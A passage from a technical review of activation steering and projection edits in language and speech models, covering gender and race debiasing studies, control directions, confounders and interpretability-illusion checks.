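| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 → 0.00014 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

The edit made the two versions more alike inside the model, but their recommendations differed more. In Qwen3-32B, the difference between the recommendation lists more than doubled. The team measured only these three conditions, and the figures for the other three in their summary are estimates.

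Lu and colleagues suggest that suppressing gender destabilises the recommendations. That may be right, but they did not test any control directions, so the instability may have nothing to do with gender. Deleting any direction at five layers could make a model's choices more erratic, and so increase the differences between its responses to two nearly identical prompts. Deleting random directions would test this. Comparing two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail would also help, by showing how much the lists change without a meaningful difference between the prompts.

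### Gender in language models

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, got much better results from a similar projection. They built their direction from the model's own answers instead of from labels. They asked each of eight chat models which gender a sentence described, and calculated a score s, the probability of answering with a female word minus the probability of a male one. For the sentences that the model considered female, they then computed a weighted average,

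Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s,

where h is the sentence's representation and h₀ is the average for neutral sentences. Sentences that lead to a more confident answer therefore count for more. They did the same for the male sentences, scaled both averages to length one, and subtracted one from the other.

They projected this direction out at a single layer and measured the typical size of s on new sentences, which they call the bias score. For comparison, they did the same with the ordinary mean difference, which was the only other direction they tested. Four of the eight models show the range of results:

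| Model | Bias score before | After removing the mean difference | After removing the weighted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The weighted direction did better in six of the eight models, equally well in one and slightly worse in one. How well a direction predicted the model's answers was a poor guide to how well removing it worked. In Llama-3.1, the component along the weighted direction had a correlation of 0.98 with s, but removing it only halved the bias score. In Ministral, the correlation was 0.95, and removing the component reduced the bias score by 86%.

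"Bias score" is also a misleading name for what this test measures. Most of the original sentences stated the person's gender, and the team neutralised the wording in only half of the dataset. If a sentence contains "she", "female" is the right answer, and a score near zero means that the model can no longer identify the gender stated in the text. So the experiment shows that the edit can hide gender from the rest of the model, which is impressive, but it provides little evidence about whether the model treats men and women more equally.

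Two further tests of that question used the small model Qwen-1.8B. In the first, the model had to choose a pronoun in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. The direction still predicted the model's preferences, with a correlation of 0.82, but the edit worked poorly at first. Most of the new sentences had a component on the female side of zero, even when the model preferred "he", so removing it didn't correct the male-leaning sentences enough.

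The results improved when the team first subtracted the average representation of a third of the new sentences. A stronger edit, equivalent to a reflection, produced a mirror image of the original preferences. This is good evidence that the model's choice of pronoun depends on the direction, because general damage would be unlikely to produce such a symmetric reversal. Editing along a random direction would still have been a useful check.

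In the second test, the model received a person's first name and an industry and was asked for the person's job. Before the edit, the answers for men and women differed most on titles such as "software engineer" and "nurse". After the edit, the difference shrank for most of the ten most skewed titles in technology and healthcare.

### Race and gender in hiring and admissions

Two studies from 2025 tested how editing models affected their decisions about people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks asked language models which job applicants to interview. Anti-bias instructions that had worked in simple tests failed when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour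 of Black and female applicants.

The race and gender directions came from a simple synthetic dataset. After the open models were edited so that each representation had a neutral value along these directions, the remaining differences in interview rates were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions therefore worked on prompts quite different from those in the synthetic dataset.

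Nguyen and Tan had less success with transfer in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave two small language models fictional applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma 2B admitted 26% more white than Black applicants to university, and Llama 3.2 3B hired 60% more Asian than white applicants. Several kinds of prompt failed to fix these disparities.

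One study used distributed alignment search to look for directions that represent race in a model. This method swaps the components of two applicants' representations along a small set of directions, and adjusts the directions until the model decides as if the applicants' races had been swapped. Replacing each applicant's components along these directions with the average across races reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. But changing the prompt format could change how the model represented race, and there was only limited evidence that the directions generalise.

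Both studies compare the edit with prompting, which is a fair test of which remedy works better. It doesn't test whether the direction is specific, because that requires a comparison with edits along other directions.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, put more work into deciding where to edit. They aim for counterfactual fairness, which means a prediction would stay the same if the person had belonged to the other group. They create two counterfactual versions of each person's record. One changes only the protected attribute, while in the other a language model also changes any features it classifies as dependent on that attribute.

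They then run the original record through the model but replace one layer's output with its value from the counterfactual record. If the prediction changes, that layer carries some of the attribute's influence. Choosing the layer by its effect on the prediction avoids the problem Bourrel and colleagues had when the layer where the attribute was easiest to read was the wrong one to edit.

Anderson and colleagues report that steering improved counterfactual fairness on several prediction tasks. They tested it on TabPFN, a model for tabular data, so the results don't yet show that the framework works for language models. They also acknowledge that their direction may carry correlated or unrelated information. The method uses a language model to identify which features depend on the attribute, and if it identifies them incorrectly, the edit will be wrong too.

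### Why similar edits gave such different results

The most puzzling contrast is that projection made the outputs less equal in Lu and colleagues' study, while similar edits helped in the language-model studies. One possible explanation is where the edit leaves the representation. Suppose the two versions of a prompt have components of 10 and 11 along the gender direction. Projection deletes both components, so it moves the representations by 10 and 11 units to remove a difference of one. Moving both to the midpoint, 10.5, removes the same difference but shifts each by only half a unit.

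Lu and colleagues used plain projection. Their two versions were very similar, with average cosine distances equivalent to angles of about 3 to 7 degrees, so the part they shared may well have been much larger than the difference. Karvonen and Marks moved representations to a neutral value instead of to zero, and Cyberey and colleagues needed a similar correction when they turned to new sentences. Repeating Lu and colleagues' experiment with the midpoint would test this explanation with little effort.

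The successful edits were also often tested on data similar to the data used to find their directions. Cyberey and colleagues got their largest reductions on the kind of prompt they had used to build the direction, and Nguyen and Tan had trouble when the prompt format changed. Karvonen and Marks' result is the main exception, so a direction can transfer, but nobody has shown what determines whether it will.

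Another possible reason is that some teams chose their directions based on the model's behaviour. Cyberey and colleagues weighted sentences by the model's answers, and Nguyen and Tan trained their directions to change its decisions. Bourrel and colleagues used only the speakers' labels, and their edits had much less effect. The comparison is loose because the tasks are so different. Karvonen and Marks also got good results without using the hiring decisions to find their directions.

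Choosing a direction for its effect on behaviour makes it more likely to work, but makes success weaker evidence that the direction represents the attribute. A search for directions that change admissions decisions could find one that represents race, or one that represents something correlated with race that matters more to the decision, such as the applicant's perceived wealth. Either would easily outperform random directions. A stricter control would run the same search with race labels shuffled among the applicants and check whether the resulting directions equalise the decisions just as well.

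## What the controls show about causal responsibility

Suppose that shifting representations along the probe direction for sex changes a model's decisions, that hundreds of control shifts of the same length don't, and that the result holds for new people. This shows that the decisions are more sensitive to the probe direction than to the control directions tried, in this model and at this layer and shift strength. To conclude that sex is responsible for the decisions, a researcher must also show that the probe direction carries no other information that affects them, and that the unedited model uses this direction.

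### A control passed for the wrong reason

A hypothetical speech recogniser has representations with 1,024 features. Feature a responds to the speaker's sex and feature q to the quality of the recording. In the researcher's data, the women happen to have better microphones, so the two groups differ on q as well as a. Assume that these two differences are equal in size and that the groups differ on no other feature. If the noise within each group is independent across features and has the same variance in each, the probe and the mean difference give the same direction. This direction is u = (1, 1)/√2 in features a and q, and zero in the other 1,022. The recogniser's accuracy score depends only on q.

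| Direction of a shift of length 1 | Angle from u | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | 0° | 0.71 |
| Random direction | About 90° | About 0.03, up or down |
| u tilted at random | 45° | 0.50, give or take 0.02 |
| Along q | 45° | 1 |
| Along a | 45° | 0 |

The probe direction u has more than 20 times the effect of a typical random direction, so it easily passes the usual control. Random tilts of u don't reveal the problem either. Their effects follow the cosine curve, and a 45-degree tilt would have to lie 13 standard deviations from the average to have a larger effect than u. The controls in the last two rows do reveal it at the same angle, because they target recording quality and sex.

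Projecting out u is even more misleading than shifting along it. Projection removes the whole difference between the groups, so a retrained linear probe does no better than guessing and the accuracy gap between men and women disappears. This makes the speaker's sex look responsible for the gap, but sex had no effect on the score. Giving everyone the same microphone would have closed the gap without editing the representations.

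*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) uses the philosophers' term "fat-handed" for a shift like this, which changes both the intended variable and another that affects the outcome. It cites James Woodward's condition that an intervention supports a causal claim only if it affects the outcome through the intended variable alone, a condition that random controls don't test.

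Aimed controls show which feature is responsible, but they need more data. Comparing good and poor recordings among women gives the direction for recording quality, q, and comparing men and women with equally good recordings gives the direction for gender, a. The data must include quality labels and enough women with poor microphones. The more strongly the two features are correlated, the rarer such women are, and the more unusual the representations produced by shifting one feature without the other. In this example, the two aimed controls produce about equally unusual representations, so unusualness can't explain why only one works.

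The example would be harder to judge if q were voice pitch. Like chest anatomy, pitch could count either as part of sex or as a separate nuisance. The numbers in the table would be the same either way, so we can't determine from any edit whether sex is "responsible".

### A real case of the same problem

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar confound in language models. Researchers often compute a direction for correctness by contrasting right and wrong answers. But models usually give right answers a higher probability, so that direction may track the model's preference rather than correctness.

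To separate the two, the team trained one set of probes on pairs where the model preferred the right answer and another on pairs where it preferred the wrong one, always using the right answer as the positive example. They then used the probes to choose answers to new questions about science, social bias and safety. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the first set did better than choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability, and the second did worse.

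Other probes were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model preferred. They still picked the right answer for 70% to 83% of the science questions, compared with 50% to 65% for the log-probability method.

The team also steered one model, Gemma-3-4B, along the average difference between right and wrong answers, a vector built to favour right answers. On the bias and safety questions, it helped the right answer more when the model already preferred that answer, but helped the wrong answer more when the model preferred the wrong one.

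This approach also works on the speech example. Re-estimating the direction from women with poor microphones and men with good ones gives (1, −1)/√2. A shift towards "woman" now changes the score by −0.71 instead of +0.71. If the score had depended on a, the change would have been +0.71 both times.

### Several directions, one behaviour

Even without a confounder, other directions may work as well as the one tested. Under the linear rule, shifts of equal length have the same effect if they have the same cosine with the gradient. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. Luo and colleagues' steering direction had a cosine of about 0.15 with the gradient, so up to about 44 (1/0.15²) mutually perpendicular directions could have the same effect.

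In an extreme case, a gradient search started from one vector that makes the small chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B answer in computer code. It found more than 800 other vectors that have much the same effect, all perpendicular to the first and to each other, in a model whose representations have 2,048 numbers. This does not necessarily mean that the model has hundreds of separate ways to represent code.

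The lengths suggest a less dramatic explanation. The first vector had a length of 7 and the others about 20, and those shortened to 7 stopped working. The first vector would therefore have seemed specific in an equal-length control. A single gradient could explain the effects of all the vectors if the first had a cosine of 0.10 with it and the others 0.035 each. In that case, at least one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also produce code, which would be easy to check.

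*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes the stronger claim that infinitely many vectors steer a model identically. A small shift αv changes the model's outputs by roughly αJv, where the matrix J lists how fast each output changes with each number in the representation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves αJv unchanged. Such a v₀ exists whenever the rank of J is lower than the representation's number of dimensions.

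The algebra is right, but it is unclear how many such silent directions real models have. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number from how representations vary across 200 prompts. This method can reveal at most 199 directions of variation, however many the model responds to. Venkatesh and Kurapath also acknowledge that they haven't verified the link to J.

Their experiments show that adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector produces similar behaviour but not identical outputs. They tested this on two models and five traits, such as politeness. Text classifiers scored the results almost the same with and without the added vector, with an average difference of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the model's raw output scores 54% to 105% as far as steering had.

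In another test, two ways of computing a sentiment direction for Llama gave vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet texts steered with each vector had similar sentiment scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so a test like this should first show that each one clearly outperforms no steering.

### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

An edit can also change a model's behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use to make its decisions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows this for activation patching, which replaces a representation's component along a direction with the component from another input.

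Their example is a network with three hidden features. For an input x, the features are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first feature contains the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

For x = 1, the features are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Replacing the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from x = 5 adds 2 to each of the first two features, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The edit works only by making h₂ nonzero, and h₂ is zero for every real input, so the matching output doesn't show that the network keeps its input along this direction.

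A mean difference mostly avoids the pure form of this problem, because a feature that is always zero can't differ between groups. A lightly penalised probe is more exposed because it can give a large weight to a feature that barely varies. The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction by its effect on behaviour, as Nguyen and Tan did for race in admissions decisions.

Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks:

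- Split the direction into the part that later layers respond to (h₂ in the example) and the part they ignore (h₁), and patch along the first part alone. In the example nothing happens, because h₂ is zero for both inputs. If the effect survives, that is evidence against the illusion.
- Compare how much real inputs vary along the two parts. A part that hardly varies is probably dormant.

For a shift, only the second check helps, because adding a fixed amount to h₂ changes the output whatever the real inputs look like.

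The problem also occurs in a real language model. Makelov and colleagues found a direction that reduced the model's preference for one name over another by 46.7%, while patching the whole output of the same component gave −8%. A larger effect than the full patch is suspicious but not conclusive, since *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine had one too. Checking the size of the edit doesn't identify a spurious direction either, because replacing a representation's value along one direction never moves it further than replacing all of it.

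In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their edits. The definition may well be too broad, but that matters less for responsibility, because a pathway that is inactive on every real application can't have affected any real applicant.

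Long shifts can also activate pathways that real inputs don't use. Suppose a later feature stays at zero until the component along u exceeds 10, and no real input goes above 8. A shift of 5 can raise an input's component from 8 to 13 and turn the feature on, while a shift of 1 can raise it to at most 9, which leaves the feature off. An effect that appears only at large strengths is therefore weak evidence about how the model makes decisions on unshifted inputs.

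### Sufficient and necessary

Adding a signal tests whether it is sufficient to change the behaviour, while deleting it tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can have different results when a model keeps the same information in two places, such as the vectors for two different words. This can happen, for example, if both copies are present for women and absent for men, and the researcher edits only one.

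| How the model uses the copies | Adding one copy for a man | Deleting one copy for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | Changes the output | Changes nothing |
| It needs both | Changes nothing | Changes the output |

In the first row, a shift test detects that the model responds to the attribute, but a projection test doesn't. In the second row, only the projection test detects it. The model uses the attribute in both cases, so a single negative result doesn't show that the attribute is unused. Amnesic probing goes further than most methods because it both deletes and restores the information.

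Even when both tests are positive, the attribute may not be the cause. In the speech example, shifting along u changes the score and deleting u closes the gap, even though the microphones cause it.

### When an edit does nothing

A null result is ambiguous partly because the model may hold copies of the removed information elsewhere. A language model's attention layers pass information between words, so later layers can recover what an edit removed from one word's vector. In *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) avoid this by editing only the final layer, just before the model makes its prediction, but the experiment then can't show how earlier layers use the information.

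Xu and Sun ran into the same problem with more elaborate edits. They tried to make models reason like a Kantian or a utilitarian without instructions. At every layer, they replaced the vector for the prompt's last token with the one from a prompt that included explicit instructions. This reproduced the instructed model's probabilities for the next token. But the full response showed at most a tenth of the effect of real instructions, presumably because the model kept attending to the original prompt, which had no instructions.

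Later layers can also undo an edit, as happened when a shift towards women's voices faded almost completely inside Wav2Vec2.

Sometimes the cause is the choice of test cases. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, study how a small shift v changes the total probability P of the words that express a concept. They show that the change is approximately a product of three factors:

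σ(Jv) × √(P(1 − P)) × corr(r, Jv).

Here r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviation σ and the correlation both weight each word by its current probability. They call the three factors, in order, capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how strongly the shift moves the outputs, and alignment is whether the outputs move in the right direction.

Responsiveness is 0.5 when the model gives the concept's words a 50% probability, but 0.03 when it gives them a 0.1% probability. The same edit could therefore seem effective on borderline applicants and ineffective on applicants the model is nearly certain to reject.

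Shafran and Geva tested this with 50 concepts in four language models. The steering effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low, compared with cases where all three factors were high. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote. The best direction for a concept also varied widely between texts, so a fixed direction can work on some inputs and fail on others.

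### Predicting the sign in advance

An experiment is stronger when researchers predict which outputs should rise, fall or stay the same. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) took such predictions from English grammar in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*.

In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". But if the model represents the gap as inside the clause "the officers love", it should predict "are". So an edit that marks the gap as inside the clause should cause more errors, and one that marks it as outside should cause fewer. Neither edit should affect the error rate if both nouns are singular or the sentence has no such clause.

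AlterRep uses INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It flips any component on the wrong side and multiplies all eight by four. The team used only past-tense verbs to find the directions, because "loved" is the same with a singular or plural subject. This kept out most information about singular and plural, the most obvious confounder. They also included similar sentences without a relative clause, so the same words appeared both inside and outside relative clauses.

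In the middle layers of BERT-base, the "inside" edit raised the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, though it was only 8% to begin with. On sentences the model had been getting wrong, the "outside" edit lowered it by up to 16 points. The probability of an error didn't change significantly on sentences where no change was expected, and edits along ten random sets of directions had very small effects that didn't fit the predictions.

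If an edit's effects match the predicted pattern, general disturbance is an unlikely explanation, because it would not be expected to produce that pattern. Many confounders are also unlikely, since they would have to produce the same pattern. This test doesn't help interpret null results. Probes could detect the clauses at every layer, but the edits worked only in the middle layers, and the team warns that later nonlinear layers might explain a negative result.

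Decisions about people rarely follow rules as clear as those of grammar. A substitute is to change the attribute in the input, for example by swapping only a first name, and measure how each decision changes. If shifting the representation captures the same information, it should change the same decisions in the same direction. Names also suggest other things, such as class and age, so the comparison is less reliable when the swap changes those too.

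### Scoring what the edit changed

Canby and colleagues measure whether an edit changed the intended property (completeness) and left others alone (selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang use in a different sense). Nobody can directly observe what a representation contains, so they train separate neural-network probes on separate data to approximate an "oracle" that would always identify its contents correctly.

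Both scores use total variation distance, which for two groups is the difference between two probabilities. If an edit should make everyone look like a woman, and the oracle then assigns "woman" a probability of 0.9, the distance from the target is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9.

If the edit is meant to remove the attribute, the target is 50/50. An oracle that still outputs 80/20 is 0.3 from the target. The largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

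For selectivity, suppose the first edit changes the probability that the recording is good from 0.9 to 0.6. The distance is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. The overall reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.9 × 0.67/(0.9 + 0.67) = 0.77.

The team tested this on BERT with sentences like "The girl with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "girl", not "keys". No method consistently scored well on both measures. Edits that removed the subject's grammatical number were always far less complete than edits that switched it.

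That second result may partly reflect the scoring. About 70% of the test subjects were singular. If an edit removed all the information and the oracle defaulted to that proportion, it would output 70/30 and the edit would score only 0.6. The oracle is also a neural network, and linear removal isn't designed to prevent neural networks from recovering information.

Still, a selectivity score would reveal that the shift along u in the speech example changes recording quality as much as sex. It can detect such side effects only for properties that someone thought to label, and it doesn't show whether the model uses either property.

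### Competing targets

Xu and Sun's test, published in October 2026, compares a direction with one built the same way for a rival target and does not require a list of possible confounders.

They computed one vector by contrasting an instruction to reason like a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows, with a neutral instruction. They computed another the same way for a utilitarian, who judges an act by the welfare it produces. A second language model scored every response from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework. A vector counts as specific if it raises its own framework's score by at least 1/12 more than the other vector does.

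Explicit instructions separated the frameworks easily. Each instruction raised its own framework's score and lowered the other's, by 0.75 to 1 in total. The vectors didn't separate the frameworks, and in three models all 18 settings in the main experiment came out below 1/12. At the lower strength, between a fifth and more than half of the matched pairs of edits produced identical text.

Both vectors mostly encode a request to apply some ethical framework. If s is their average, they can be written as s + d and s − d, and d accounts for only 5% to 8% of their squared length, so they are about 26 to 33 degrees apart. In an early round on a few practice dilemmas, three settings passed the usual checks, including beating random vectors, even though the choice of framework made almost no difference.

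Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone did pass the test at twice their natural length, so the test can be passed. The main experiment used only eight moral dilemmas, but the team repeated one setting on 24 more and the result held.

The test is also useful for protected attributes. Adding "The applicant is a woman" to a prompt both brings up gender and specifies which one. A direction that contrasts this prompt with one lacking the sentence could therefore change decisions just because gender came up. The test checks for this with a rival direction that uses "The applicant is a man" instead. Contrasting the two sentences directly, as Lu and colleagues did, already cancels the effect of mentioning gender.

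Xu and Sun also handle negative results better than most. To show that there is no difference, they check that the upper end of the confidence interval is below a margin they fixed in advance, rather than relying on a lack of significance. But their test can't detect a confounder that separates the two targets. In the speech example, the direction for men is exactly opposite to the one for women, so the pair would pass easily even though microphones explain the whole effect.

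### Readable long before it can be steered

Detecting something is also different from being able to control it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, September 2026) tracked both through the training of six Pythia language models, using eight checkpoints of each. On tasks with a designated answer, a linear probe could predict the target with an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the earliest checkpoint onwards in every model.

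Xun then shifted the representations along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the answer with that of random shifts of the same length. In 43 of the 48 versions, the probe direction did no better or worse than random ones. In four it pushed the model away from the answer, and in one it helped. At this threshold, chance alone would produce about two exceptions.

The edits mostly never worked, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal. The one positive result was in the largest model, and it had disappeared by the next saved version.

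A shift of fixed length is also a different test at different points in training, because its relative size changes. In the largest model, the typical component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a shift of length 1 went from about 26 times the typical component to less than half of it. In the two largest models, even the biggest effect in the experiment would have been indistinguishable from noise. The study is good evidence that a near-perfect probe doesn't guarantee a useful edit. It is much weaker evidence about whether the models use the information, and it didn't include other ways of computing the direction.

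Shafran and Geva try to close this gap with "causal probes." They find the 128 directions to which a model's outputs are most sensitive and restrict the probe to those. Across models, the median steering score rose by 29%, with gains ranging from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. The probes' median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

The restriction removes one cause of null results, but it can make confounding worse. In the speech example, the output responds only to q, so a causal probe's direction would turn from (1, 1)/√2 to (0, 1). A shift of length 1 would then change the score by 1 instead of 0.71, or 41% more. If the groups differ by two standard deviations on each feature, the probe's accuracy at telling men from women would fall from 92% to 84%. The new direction would represent only microphone quality, but it would look like a direction for sex that steers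 much better and detects slightly worse.
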